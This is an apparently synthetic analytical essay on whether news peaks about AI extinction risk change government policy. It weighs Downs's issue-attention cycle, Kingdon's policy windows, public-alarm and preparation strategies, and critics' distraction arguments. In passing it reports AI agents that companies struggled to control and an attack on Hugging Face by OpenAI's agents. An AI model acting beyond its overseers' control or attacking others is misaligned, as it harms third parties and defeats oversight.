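# Media attention to AI extinction risk and its effect on policy

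## The coverage peaks since ChatGPT and how to judge their effects

Some people who build, study or campaign about advanced artificial intelligence say it could kill all or nearly all humans. News coverage of this claim has come in bursts since OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022. Advocates, the people and organisations that publicly press governments or companies to act on the risk, tend to treat each burst as a chance to win new rules. Some of their critics think the bursts have already produced too many rules. Both groups assume that coverage influences what governments do, which evidence can help test.

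Extinction coverage means news and commentary about the claim that AI could cause human extinction, whether supportive or critical. A peak is a short period when this coverage rises well above its usual level, or baseline. A policy payoff is a government action that would have come later, in a weaker form, or not at all without the coverage.

Several companies are trying to build AI systems that outperform people at most intellectual work. Nobody has shown a reliable way to make such a system's goals match human interests, a problem researchers call alignment. The argument for extinction risk is that people might be unable to stop a more capable system whose goals differ from theirs. *Artificial intelligence and existential risk* (Nerlich, 2023) quotes a remark by the physicist Stephen Hawking, reported in the British press, that the danger is AI's competence rather than malice. Geoffrey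 Hinton, a Nobel laureate and one of the founders of modern AI, has put the odds of an AI-driven catastrophe at 10% to 20%, according to *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Employees of the companies make the claim too, including Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic. He puts the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10%, according to Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026). The same article reports critics' response that the companies talk up the danger to raise their valuations and attract regulation that favours incumbents. In Techdirt's *2023: The Year Of AI Panic*, the communication researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt calls the claim an extreme ideology and attributes its spread to half a billion dollars of philanthropic funding.

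### The peaks

Six events serve as the landmarks of the period.

| Date | Trigger | In one line |
|---|---|---|
| November 2022 | ChatGPT | OpenAI put a capable, easy-to-use chatbot in front of the general public. |
| 22 March 2023 | The pause letter | The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, called on AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. |
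| 30 May 2023 | The extinction statement | The heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic signed a single sentence that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. |
| November 2023 | The OpenAI board crisis | OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. |
| September 2025 | *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* | Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published a bestselling book that argued the claim in its strongest form. |
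| 8 September 2026 | Jacob Coxon's resignation | A little-known Anthropic researcher quit and wrote on X that AI's builders believe it could kill everyone by 2030. |

Of the six events, the extinction statement, the book and Coxon's resignation most clearly drew coverage of extinction risk. ChatGPT is better understood as the start of the period than as a peak, because the first stories about it and the image generators of the time dealt with cheating students and copyright, according to Weiss-Blatt's Techdirt piece. In her account, the tone changed in February 2023, after the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose described a disturbing conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot. The pause letter is a mixed case, because many who signed it did not believe in an extinction risk and wanted to draw attention to other dangers. On Lichtenberg's reading, much of the public saw the OpenAI board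 crisis as an internal corporate story. Article counts are needed to show how high coverage rose after each event and how long it stayed there.

A list of famous events also leaves out the warnings that did not catch on. Jan Leike left OpenAI in May 2024 with a post that Lichtenberg considers nearly identical to Coxon's, and it drew 6.1 million views. Mrinank Sharma left Anthropic in February 2026 with the warning that "the world is in peril" and reached roughly a million in 48 hours. In July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies, Anthropic co-founders among them, asked the US government to support tools for pacing AI development. Coxon's post had passed 150 million views two days after he wrote it, by the count of Forlini (2026), and 170 million a week later, by that of the newsletter Understanding AI. (A view is one appearance of a post on a screen. It tells us little about how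 many people read the post, and less about how many agreed.)

Lichtenberg offers two explanations for why Coxon's post spread so widely when the message had hardly changed, and thinks they may work together. The first is that American opinion turned against data centres, the large computing sites that AI needs, between February 2026 and the summer, so Coxon found an audience already angry with the industry. The second is what the scholars Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein call an availability cascade, in which a belief comes to seem more plausible because people keep hearing it. A cascade can spread a true warning as easily as a false one, so the reach of Coxon's post is no evidence that he is right. Anger about data centres also makes the effect of a coverage peak harder to judge, because it can push politicians to act on AI whether or not anyone writes about extinction. Action that follows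 a peak may therefore result more from that anger than from the coverage.

### Downs's issue-attention cycle

The best-known account of why attention comes in bursts is the "issue-attention cycle", which the economist Anthony Downs set out in *Up and Down with Ecology* (1972), an article about the American environmental movement. He argued that public alarm over most domestic "crises" depends less on changes in real conditions than on a regular cycle of rising interest and then growing boredom. The cycle has five stages, which vary in length but almost always come in the same order.

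1. *The pre-problem stage.* A bad condition exists and some experts are alarmed, but the public has not noticed. For AI this stage lasted at least fifteen years. Nerlich searched British newspapers for articles that paired AI with "existential risk" and found the first in 2007 and only about 200 by June 2023. When Cambridge academics helped to set up a Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in 2012, some tabloids called it the centre for Terminator studies.

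2. *Alarmed discovery and euphoric enthusiasm.* A dramatic event, or something else, wakes the public up, and people are confident that society can fix the problem soon. Late spring 2023 fits well. The extinction statement appeared on 30 May, and by 8 June *The Times* had a headline about a British-hosted summit that would "rein in" existential AI risk. *Time* magazine's cover of 12 June announced the end of humanity.

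3. *Realising the cost of significant progress.* People learn that a solution would take a great deal of money and real sacrifices, partly because the arrangements behind the problem benefit many of them. With AI, the cost shows as soon as anyone proposes to slow down. A company that stops alone risks falling behind its rivals, which is the dilemma that Axios describes inside Anthropic and OpenAI.

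4. *Gradual decline of intense public interest.* Some people get discouraged, some push the frightening thought away, and others grow bored, while a newer issue takes the audience. Leike's resignation in May 2024, a year after the extinction statement, is a possible example: a senior figure gave a serious warning and the response was modest. It is only a possible one, since Lichtenberg explains the same response by the lack of any public backlash to build on.

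5. *The post-problem stage.* The issue drops into a long twilight, with occasional returns of interest. Organisations that governments created in the excited phase usually survive it, and parts of the old problem can attach themselves to a new one. Britain's AI Safety Institute, founded in November 2023, outlasted the headlines of that year. The extinction claim's return in September 2026, on the back of anger over data centres, looks like the attachment that Downs had in mind.

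Downs thought a problem was likely to go through the cycle if most people do not suffer from it, its causes benefit a majority or a powerful minority, and it has no intrinsically exciting qualities or has lost them. Extinction risk from AI fits these conditions imperfectly. Nobody has suffered from it yet, so people are not reminded of it in daily life, but everybody would suffer if the claim is right. The industry and its customers clearly gain from fast development. Downs's own example of an exciting problem was the urban riots of the 1960s, which held public interest until they stopped, or at least until television stopped showing them. Extinction cannot be shown repeatedly on the news in that way, but smaller incidents can. In the summer of 2026, according to Understanding AI, there was steady news of companies struggling to control their AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks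 on their own.

Downs observed that objective conditions are usually far worse before the public discovers a problem than afterwards. If the extinction claim is right, AI is a more serious mismatch with this pattern, because the systems of 2026 are more capable than those of 2012 and so more dangerous. A model based only on boredom would then be misleading, because new evidence keeps arriving and can restart the cycle. Even Downs allowed that a problem that has been through the cycle keeps a higher average level of attention than one that never has, which means a peak can raise the baseline.

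The issue-attention cycle is also less bleak for policy than people often assume. *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs's account against the record of government organisations and found that organisational activity was highest during the peak of public concern or immediately after it. This suggests looking for policy effects around those times, but it does not show that the concern caused the activity, since one event can set off both.

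### Kingdon's three streams

Downs explained why attention fades. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon asked why governments take up an idea after ignoring it for years, and his answer gives public attention a smaller role. *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, by DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, explains that Kingdon's framework deals with policymaking under ambiguity, when there is more than one way to think about the same problem. AI fits this description because one person can see an incident with an AI agent as a cybersecurity failure, another as corporate negligence and a third as an early sign of extinction. Kingdon described three streams of activity that run mostly independently of one another.

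In the problem stream, officials come to see a condition as something they ought to fix. Statistics, a disaster or a public scandal can prompt this change. Coxon's resignation is another example, because it gave legislators who had never read a paper on alignment a frightening sentence from a named insider.

The stream of proposals comes from specialists, who draft, criticise and combine ideas, often long before anyone in power wants one. The ideas that survive tend to be workable, affordable and acceptable to the people who would have to carry them out. One AI example is the pause letter, which Techdirt quotes as demanding a halt of at least six months, with a government moratorium if the labs would not agree quickly. The letter also set a technical threshold, but left others to design the enforcement. Coxon's post offered less of a proposal, and Forlini complained that he had not answered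 the essential question of what people were supposed to do.

The stream of politics consists of the public mood, pressure from organised interests, elections, changes of personnel and the legislative calendar. These may not all favour legislation at the same time. In September 2026, the public mood had turned against the AI industry and more American politicians than ever were discussing AI risk, but the House of Representatives had just begun a seven-week recess. Understanding AI judged it unlikely that any AI legislation would pass before the new year.

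Kingdon said that a policy window opens when a recognised problem, a ready proposal and favourable politics coincide. Windows rarely stay open for long, and most close unused because attention shifts to another problem, officials decide they have done enough, or a sympathetic minister leaves. Proposals have to exist before the attention arrives, because a peak leaves no time to write them.

The length of a peak may matter less than its timing. One week of headlines might be enough if a finished bill is waiting in committee and the votes are close, while six months might achieve nothing if no bill exists or the legislature is not in session. But once a law has passed, anyone can claim that a policy window must have been open. The idea explains something only when we can identify the window beforehand, from facts such as a recess, a scheduled vote or a published bill.

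### Grades of policy payoff

An issue can reach the agenda without leading to a policy. Brookings' *From agenda setting to policy adoption* (2026) counts adoption as successful only when government selects an idea over its competitors and formally makes it public policy. Much of what follows a peak in coverage falls short of that, so it helps to sort the results from weak to strong.

Mentions by officials are the weakest grade. Lichtenberg reports that Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell" within about 48 hours of Coxon's post. A mention is easy to make and binds nobody, although other politicians may take it as a sign that the subject is safe to raise.

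Hearings go further because they take up legislators' time and put testimony on the record. In 2024, William Saunders told a US Senate committee that he had resigned from OpenAI because he had lost faith in its ability to make responsible decisions. But a committee can hear such testimony without acting on it.

Voluntary commitments and summits come next. When a company makes a promise to a government, or governments sign a joint declaration, outsiders can compare later conduct with the text. Breaking the promise carries no legal penalty.

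New public bodies and executive orders involve staff, budgets and instructions that civil servants must follow, but they are easier to undo than laws. President Biden issued an order on AI in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025.

Binding law is the strongest grade of policy effect because courts can enforce the duties it creates and only another law can remove them. A bill does not count as binding law until it passes, so Senator Bernie Sanders's work on legislation to pause AI development counts as a mention for now.

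The scale measures how hard an action is to ignore or reverse, not how useful it is. A narrow statute may well do less to reduce extinction risk than a testing institute with good staff and access to the most advanced models.

### Four tests for crediting a peak

An action, whatever its grade, is an effect of a coverage peak only if the coverage made a difference to it. Nobody can observe the same months without the coverage, so this section uses four tests instead.

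The simplest test is whether the action came after the peak. This depends on the date of the decision, since a government may announce in June what ministers settled in January. An action that officials had settled before the peak cannot be a result of it, but a later decision is only very weak evidence that the peak had an effect.

A policy action that follows a peak in coverage was not necessarily caused by it. In a hypothetical country, ministers decide in January to create an AI testing office, fund it in March and schedule its opening for 1 June. On 20 May a group of scientists publishes a letter about extinction, which fills the front pages for a week. The office opens on schedule twelve days after the letter, and the organisers list it among their achievements, although they had nothing to do with it. A longer list of such sequences would add little evidence of their influence. If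 this government acts on AI once a month on average, at random times, the chance of at least one action in the two months after any given date is 1 − e⁻², or about 86%. For six random dates at least two months apart, the chance that an action follows every one within two months is about 42%. Anyone who watches Washington, the American states, London and Brussels at once will see far more than one action a month, and will find something after every peak.

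We also have to check whether the action was already under way before the peak, by looking for earlier drafts, consultations and budget lines. The invented testing office no longer counts as an effect of the coverage once someone finds the January decision. Research on agenda-setting, the influence of news coverage on which issues the public and officials treat as important, gives reason to expect that many claimed effects will fail this check. Walgrave and Van Aelst (2006), in *Mass Media's Political Agenda Setting Power*, cite a 1977 study by Jack Walker of three safety laws that passed the US Senate, which found that the *New York Times* followed the legislative process rather than leading it. They also quote Kingdon, who found in interviews with Washington insiders that examples of media importance were "fairly rare". Both findings predate social media, and a post that reaches 170 million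 views in a week may work differently.

Coverage may speed up or strengthen a policy action that was already under way. If the March plan for the testing office covered only fraud and bias, and the office opened in June with an extra unit for catastrophic risk, coverage may have led to the unit even though the office was already planned. Comparing drafts from before and after a peak is tedious, but I would trust it over any list of dates.

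The third test is whether the content of the action addresses catastrophic risk. Rules on dangerous capabilities, safety testing before release or loss of control meet this test. Restrictions on data centres mostly do not, though they might slow AI development as a side effect. In the summer of 2026 the governors of Texas and Pennsylvania, one from each party, moved to pause or restrict data centres. They may have been responding to concern about electricity rates, since 77% of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey cited by Lichtenberg worried that rates would rise. If the governors had acted a month after Coxon's post, many people would have credited him, and the quickest way to correct them would have been to point to the text of the measures.

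The final test is whether the officials involved say that the coverage influenced them. This is the only test that bears directly on cause, but it depends on witnesses who have an interest in the answer. Politicians may prefer to say that evidence persuaded them, or they may want to look responsive to public fear. Advocates can overstate the influence of coverage to impress donors, and critics can overstate it too. Weiss-Blatt describes extinction claims spreading from the mass media, through lobbying, into politicians' talking points, and a writer who wants to expose an influence campaign has reason to find it influential. Minutes, emails and drafts from the time deserve more weight than interviews given years later. If an action came after the peak, was new and dealt with catastrophic risk, but no official has linked it to the coverage, an effect is only plausible.

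## Two views of what brings policy: public alarm or prepared insiders

Advocates who hope media attention will change policy have to decide what to do before the next peak in coverage. Some believe that officials will take strong action on extinction risk only when the public is alarmed, so they try to reach as many people as possible with a blunt message. Others expect any alarm to pass and think the result depends on who already has a draft law, trained staff and trusted contacts. Most organisations do some of both, but their budgets are limited, and a message that frightens a television audience may make it harder to get a meeting with a senator's adviser.

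### The case for public alarm

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work, has published a detailed argument for bluntness. MIRI (2024) wants the major powers to shut down the worldwide development of frontier AI, the most capable systems of the day. It expects ordinary politics to fail at this because legislators build coalitions by trading concessions, which tends to weaken strong bills. It concludes that governments will pass and enforce strong enough laws if and only if policymakers come to understand that misaligned AI smarter than humans would kill everyone, including their own children.

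Both halves of that "if and only if" are doubtful. A prime minister could fully accept the danger and still refuse to stop, for fear that a rival country would carry on. Governments also restrict technologies for reasons unrelated to the worst outcome, as the fights over data centres suggest. MIRI's narrower claim that compromise is unlikely to produce a worldwide shutdown is more plausible, but it is of little use to anyone who would settle for less than a shutdown.

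MIRI's plan mainly targets policymakers and their staff. The public also matters to the plan because elected officials want to please their constituents, and because approaching only policymakers is expensive and probably insufficient. Some policymakers cannot check technical claims and will ask advisers, so MIRI also wants to reach advisers who think carefully about risk, particularly those with national security experience. MIRI adds that even an unpopular proposal helps once people are discussing it, because it then falls within the Overton window, the range of policies that a politician can support without seeming extreme.

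Several people advised MIRI's communications manager to be more diplomatic, so as to build credibility and not lose it by seeming weird. MIRI declined, arguing that plenty of other organisations already take the diplomatic route and that many of their staff won't say in public what they say in private, so somebody has to state the frightening part plainly. It also thinks that audiences are numb to political manoeuvring and that a softened message cannot motivate a measure as drastic as the one it wants. MIRI offers no data for these judgements and admits that the effect of op-eds, podcasts and interviews is hard to measure.

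MIRI does not expect one burst of news to persuade people by itself. It separates "wave" content, which follows the news cycle, from "rock" content, such as books and websites, which stays useful for years. In its model, someone hears a spokesperson on a talk show, looks up the book, and then subscribes to a newsletter that keeps their attention on the subject. Even this publicity strategy depends on preparation, because the material has to exist before a surge of attention brings people to it.

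PauseAI, an international campaign group, treated the September 2026 peak as an emergency. In *Crunch Time is Now. Drop Everything*, published on the Monday after Coxon resigned, its chief executive, Maxime Fournes, urged people in AI safety to leave their other work for a few days, contact journalists and policymakers, go to protests and speak out. He thought the Overton window was as open as it was likely to get and would soon close. He also said that cold emails offering a briefing worked surprisingly often, because politicians and journalists wanted to discuss the issue but knew they lacked the technical background. If he is right, public alarm created the demand for briefings, but meeting it required people who already knew the subject.

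PauseAI also makes a longer-term argument. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it*, Matilda da Rui and Fournes claim that a social movement would make government efforts on AI more likely to succeed, and that people worried about the risk have badly neglected building one. In replies to critics, Fournes said he expects no strong action, even from sympathetic officials, without public pressure, because a binding international pause would constrain both companies and governments that want technological supremacy. He argued that the companies are few and have a great deal at stake, so they organise themselves, whereas the public's interest in survival is spread so widely that somebody has to organise it.

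When critics cited a recent executive ban as a counterexample, Fournes conceded that it would be too strong to say officials never act without a public constituency. He now claims only that they need one for strong, lasting and internationally coordinated measures. He added that when an executive acts overnight without a constituency, another can reverse the action just as quickly. The fate of Biden's AI order fits that description, though a large constituency might not have saved it, since an incoming president who answers to different voters could still have revoked it.

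Groups with more money than PauseAI have collected signatures on a larger scale. The Future of Life Institute did so with the pause letter, and Fournes says ControlAI, another campaign group, recruits signatories and newsletter subscribers. He regards such support as the visible layer of a movement and wants PauseAI to build the layer underneath, made up of people who take on the issue as their own and persuade those around them.

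Advocates can point to quick responses from leaders. After the extinction statement of 2023, Barten and PauseAI founder Meindertsma noted that the UN Secretary-General and the British prime minister had echoed the warning, and predicted that other leaders would follow. Repeating a warning is the weakest kind of policy response. They also cited the prime minister's £100 million for AI safety research, which would be much better evidence if the warning led ministers to commit the money.

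### A randomised test of news coverage

Editors choose stories that their readers already care about, so when coverage and public discussion of a subject rise together, either could have caused the other. King, Schneer and White (2017), in *How the news media activate public expression and influence national agendas*, addressed this problem by persuading American news outlets to schedule some of their articles by coin toss.

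For each experiment the researchers chose one of eleven policy areas, such as immigration, and two to five outlets agreed on a narrower subject within it. Each outlet prepared roughly one article. The researchers then picked two consecutive weeks in which they expected no major news in that area and flipped a coin to choose the week when the outlets would publish the articles, usually on the Tuesday. In the other week the outlets tried not to publish more than usual on the subject. The researchers ran 35 of these experiments between October 2014 and March 2016. On average the outlets published 10.66 articles in the policy area in the chosen weeks and 7.72 in the comparison weeks, a difference of about three.

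The main outcome was the number of Twitter posts about the whole policy area. The extra articles led to 13,166 additional posts over the week, equal to about 62.7% of one day's normal volume. Spread over six days, the increase averaged about 10% a day, which is still a lot for three articles in mostly small publications.

Page views for the articles fell by 95.7% on average between the first day and the sixth, and by then the effect on the wider discussion was also close to zero.

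Only about 570 of the additional posts were about the articles' specific subject, and the rest were about the wider policy area. If extinction coverage works the same way, it may mostly lead people to talk about AI in general, including jobs and electricity bills. That could help an advocate who wants any AI regulation, but it is less useful to one who wants a treaty against superintelligence.

King and colleagues also found that, by the end of the week, the balance of opinion in the posts had moved about 2.3 percentage points towards the position of the articles. They had not designed the study to measure this precisely, and the shift was statistically significant only when they pooled five or six days. The shift also does not show that anyone changed their mind, since people who already agreed with the articles may have posted more.

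The "national agendas" in the paper's title are the subjects that people discuss in public. The experiment did not measure officials' speeches, hearings, votes or budgets, or anything else they did. It gives advocates evidence that media coverage leads to public discussion, but it did not test whether that discussion changes policy.

Even the first step may work differently for AI. The experiment's eleven policy areas did not include AI, and its outlets included *The Nation*, *The Progressive* and *In These Times*, which have left-leaning readers. The experiment was also designed to cover quiet weeks, when effects may be smaller than at other times. A peak in coverage may have a much larger total effect, but three more articles probably add very little when every outlet is already running the story.

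### When parliaments follow the news

Studies of parliaments come closer to policy, although researchers cannot assign news at random. Vliegenthart, Walgrave and colleagues (2016), in *Do the media set the parliamentary agenda?*, compared news coverage with 97,634 parliamentary questions in Belgium, Denmark, France, the Netherlands, Spain, Switzerland and the United Kingdom. They used newspaper front pages for most countries and radio news for Denmark. They sorted every story and question by topic, then tested whether a topic's share of the news in one month predicted its share of questions in the next, controlling for parliament's earlier attention to it.

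When a topic's share of the news rose by one percentage point, its share of questions rose by about 0.13 points the following month. The effect of questions on news was less than a quarter as strong. In separate analyses by country, the effect of news on questions was statistically significant in every country except France.

The effect is reliable but small. If AI's share of front-page news rose by five percentage points for a month, the model would predict a rise of about 0.6 points in AI's share of questions, or six more questions in every thousand. Science, technology and communications, the category where most AI stories would probably fall, averaged 3.2% of the news in the study and 2.0% of the questions. These figures come from ordinary months between 1995 and 2011, so a story as large as Coxon's resignation could have a disproportionate effect.

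Opposition parties responded about twice as strongly as government parties. The gap was wide in countries that the researchers classed as having single-party government, including Britain. In these countries, the estimates imply a response of about 0.16 points from opposition parties and 0.07 from the governing party. Members of coalition governments took up news stories more readily than single-party governments did, perhaps because they could use them to criticize their partners. In a system like Britain's, then, the politicians who respond most to coverage are those least able to pass a law.

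A parliamentary question is also an easy response. Vliegenthart and colleagues call questions a typical symbolic activity because they have no direct consequences for policy. They warn that for bills and laws, the news might follow politics instead.

Earlier research supports the warning. Walgrave and Van Aelst's 2006 review compared 19 studies that seemed to contradict one another. *Minimal or Massive* (Van Aelst and Walgrave, 2011) later counted eight that had found considerable media influence on politicians, four that had found some, and seven that had found little or none. Differences in what the studies measured explained much of the disagreement. All the studies that found strong effects had looked at symbolic action, such as the subjects of a president's speeches and press briefings. Studies of laws or the allocation of money found much less influence, and one found no link between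 coverage and later public spending.

So the evidence supports the claim that coverage affects what politicians say more than it affects laws. But it may understate slow effects. A law inspired by a scare can take two years to pass, and a study that looks for a response within a month or two would miss it. Coverage may also affect policy without putting a new subject on the agenda. Van Aelst (2014), in *Media, political agendas and public policy*, argues that the media define and frame issues, and let politicians and other actors respond to one another on a few central subjects. A legislator who worries privately about extinction may find it easier to act after seeing colleagues express the same worry on television.

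Politicians follow the news partly because they treat it as a sign of what voters want. According to Walgrave and Van Aelst, coverage can influence politicians this way even if it doesn't change public opinion, as long as they believe it does. Coverage could therefore lead to action without any public alarm. But Walgrave and Van Aelst expect the effect to be weaker where frequent polls show politicians public opinion more directly. This may apply to AI, since pollsters often ask Americans about it.

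Their review also suggests which issues the news can push onto the political agenda. The media should have more influence when an issue is new and when people cannot observe it in their own lives, and both are true of extinction risk. They should also have more influence when coverage defines the problem clearly and points to a solution, which somewhat supports MIRI's bluntness. Coverage of extinction risk rarely does this for long, since most journalists will quote a critic and advocates disagree about the remedy. The media should have less influence when responsibility is diffuse, and no single office is responsible for preventing extinction from AI. Walgrave and Van Aelst borrowed several of these expectations from research on the general public, so they are hypotheses about politicians that need testing.

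### The case for preparing in advance

The same research helps explain why others prefer preparation. Politicians who respond to the news must act while the public is still paying attention. A statement takes an hour, but a serious policy needs votes, agreements, procedures and often a new agency. Walgrave and Van Aelst therefore expect quick responses to be mostly symbolic and substantial ones to be slow, and responses to be rarely both quick and substantial. A finished draft makes a substantial response quicker, because much of the slow work is done before the headlines appear.

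Kingdon's interviews on health and transport policy in Washington showed that specialists promoted proposals for years before they had a chance of being adopted. They circulated papers, gave speeches and introduced bills they knew would fail, so that the idea would be familiar when a policy window opened. Kingdon called this "softening up". He also found that people with a favourite solution commonly waited for a problem to attach it to. A bill that fails in a quiet year may therefore be useful preparation or a waste of time, and it is hard to know which until a window opens.

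Rob Wiblin, a podcast host at the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, applies this reasoning to AI. He thinks Coxon's resignation and the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents did more than any other events to build support in Congress for action on AI. He thinks overcoming a presidential veto will probably take another event at least as shocking. Such an event could make politicians 10 or 100 times more willing to act, and the following days and weeks could be the most important in AI policy. He wants some people to pursue modest laws now, both for the laws' own value and for the experience and relationships they would gain. But he thinks many others should draft excellent legislation now, while they can still think carefully.

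Wiblin also explains how preparation could go wrong. People who draft AI rules today try to interfere with companies as little as possible. After a severe incident, the public might want more interference, and a bill designed to minimize it would look weak. Legislators who had never followed AI would get involved and need to explain the bill to voters in a sentence or two. He expects the slogan to be "ban superintelligence". Specialists who have prepared only a delicate technical compromise may be little better off than if they had prepared nothing.

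Drafts also go out of date quickly in this field. A bill that used the pause letter's threshold, systems more powerful than GPT-4, would by now cover many everyday products. To stay ready, an organisation has to keep revising its text, replace contacts who leave office, and pay for this work during years when it has little to show its donors. Wiblin's multiples are also guesses, and the shock he expects may come late or in a form that leaves no time to legislate.

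### Dividing money and effort

Both groups accept that a proposal must be ready when attention peaks. Fournes wrote that advocates had to give policymakers clear requests if they wanted to turn momentum into solutions. MIRI asks governments to build an "off-switch" in advance, meaning the legal and technical arrangements to halt dangerous AI development if they later decide to. Wiblin wants a message simple enough for the public to follow.

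The two views differ over what counts as a ready proposal. Fournes asked, in a sentence or two each, for an American pause treaty with China and a British summit to prepare one. Understanding AI considered a global treaty unlikely in the short term, because recent comments from Washington and Beijing suggested the two governments were not close to a deal. Someone who believes in preparation would want a draft treaty, a way to verify compliance, and officials in both capitals who had already read the text. Fournes accepts that this work matters but leaves it to policy organisations, which he thinks are better placed to adapt the message for officials.

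A mass movement can also build contacts with politicians. In *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement*, a volunteer describes how a small PauseAI chapter shares sample emails to members of parliament and compares the replies. An experienced volunteer can join a newcomer's first meeting with a politician, or go in their place. Building these relationships is slow, but it can continue when AI is out of the headlines.

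A toy calculation shows why sensible people could still divide their money differently. Suppose the policy payoff equals attention multiplied by readiness, so that neither achieves anything alone, and an organisation has one unit of money to split between them. If it has to pay for everything itself, it should split the money equally. If events supply half a unit of attention, it should spend a quarter of its money on publicity. If other groups instead supply half a unit of readiness, it should spend three quarters on publicity.

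By this reasoning, PauseAI could be right to spend mostly on publicity, as long as policy groups have the drafts. Coxon's post is evidence against this, because the largest burst of attention so far began with one employee's resignation and did not need an expensive campaign. Advocates can reply that years of campaigning had prepared the audience for him. If so, the attention depended on earlier spending, and cutting publicity now would make the next peak smaller. Nobody has measured how much earlier campaigns contributed.

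Fournes puts the Future of Life Institute's 2024 spending at $17 million and ControlAI's budget at about ten times PauseAI's. He said one significant donation was enough to keep PauseAI going for another two months. He grants that influencing a few senior people in government has more effect than the same effort lower down, but he thinks they are very hard to steer and that industry has already spent far more on steering them. Part of his case for a movement is therefore that it is neglected, and that part would weaken if large donors began funding it.

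### Whether bluntness costs access

MIRI accepts that officials may discount its views or stop inviting it in the short term, but expects its reputation for plain speaking to make up for this. If officials stay away for longer, a blunt campaign damages the contacts that prepared insiders rely on, and the damage may spread to more moderate groups that officials associate with MIRI.

There are some signs that public campaigning has a downside. According to Fournes, Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in AI, deliberately keeps some distance from PauseAI's campaigning to protect a middle-ground position. Fournes says this hides some of the group's support. It also suggests that Bengio, who shares many of the group's worries, expects to have more influence without the association.

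The reception of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is some evidence that public alarm does little to alienate policy insiders. Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the US Federal Reserve, and several former national security officials endorsed the book before publication, despite its title. MIRI chose whom to approach, and people who disliked the book probably stayed silent, so the endorsements are weak evidence of what officials in general think. They also came mostly from people who had left government and no longer had to defend a policy. Someone still in office might read the book with interest but avoid being seen with its authors.

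Records of how many meetings blunt and diplomatic groups request, and how many they get, would be better evidence than these examples. The records would have to cover quiet months as well as peaks in attention, because an official may welcome a blunt visitor while extinction risk is in the news and ignore the same person after coverage fades. Writing about hunger strikes that three people began independently outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, PauseAI acknowledged that it is difficult to know which tactics work best.

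## The view that extinction coverage does harm

Campaigners who want an alarmed public and specialists who want a finished bill both see a peak in coverage as an opportunity, but various critics think the coverage does harm. They make three complaints, which don't depend on each other. Some say it draws attention away from harm that AI is already doing and advertises the companies responsible. Others say the press and a few rich donors are feeding a panic that leads to bad laws. And some people who want more work on AI safety fear that the public will stop listening after several alarms have come to nothing.

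### Distraction from present harms

AI already hurts people by reproducing bias in decisions about them, spreading misinformation and letting strangers make pornographic fakes of them. In June 2023, shortly after the extinction statement, the editors of *Nature* urged readers to stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday while such risks went unaddressed. "Fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive," they wrote. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes this passage and replies that people can care about both kinds of risk, and about the connections between them.

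Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, argues in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* that cybercrime, misinformation and deepfake pornography get too little notice because "unrealistic melodrama sucks away attention".

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute, argues that a story about a model that "went rogue" lets a company escape the questions people ask when a bridge falls down: who built such a weak bridge, and whether the builder had the permits and passed the inspections. Nobody asks why the bridge decided to collapse. Her argument does not depend on attention being scarce. The Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), in *AI破滅論と『終末ファシズム』、そしてアポカロプティミストとして生きること*, reports it and agrees with it. The technology writer Bode (2026), in *Lazy Journalism At The 'End Of The World'*, likewise thinks doomsday talk puts "artificial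 distance between tech execs and their bad choices". This is a fair criticism of many stories about escaped AI agents. It fits Coxon's post less well, since he named OpenAI and Anthropic and accused them of gambling with people's lives.

Some people who want the public to press for regulation also think extinction is the wrong subject. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) argues that messages about existential risk have not produced sustained mobilisation because people are reluctant to think about death, have a poor grasp of exponential growth, and see no link to their own lives. It argues that concern rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health, a claim it tested on 1,063 respondents. The paper was written ten months before Coxon's resignation, so it could not account for the largest peak. Advocates who followed its advice might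 win employment laws that do nothing about catastrophic risk.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online survey experiments that tested whether extinction stories make people care less about present harms. The 10,800 participants were 3,000 Americans recruited in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. Nobody took part twice.

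Three groups of participants each read five headlines with short opening texts. The headlines presented AI as a potential catastrophe to one group, described the harm it does now to another, and described its benefits to the third. A control group read no headlines. To keep style and political slant constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the manner of the *New York Times*. Participants in the first study then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. Because that question seemed to mix up probability and severity, participants in the second study rated how likely each outcome was within ten years and how large its impact would be. Participants in the third study answered all three questions.

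The extinction headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of AI's capacity to cause present harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant once the researchers adjusted for the number of tests. In all groups, people considered present harms more likely than existential ones.

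One result in the second study gives some support to the view that extinction coverage distracts from present harms. People who had read the extinction headlines rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though the difference narrowly missed significance after adjustment (p = 0.051). The third study found a difference of 0.11 points in the opposite direction, which was indistinguishable from zero. The third study deserves more weight because it was larger and asked each participant about every harm, while the earlier studies asked about one of each kind. Hoes drew a suitably modest conclusion, telling the University of Zurich that discussion of long-term risks does not automatically come at the expense of present ones.

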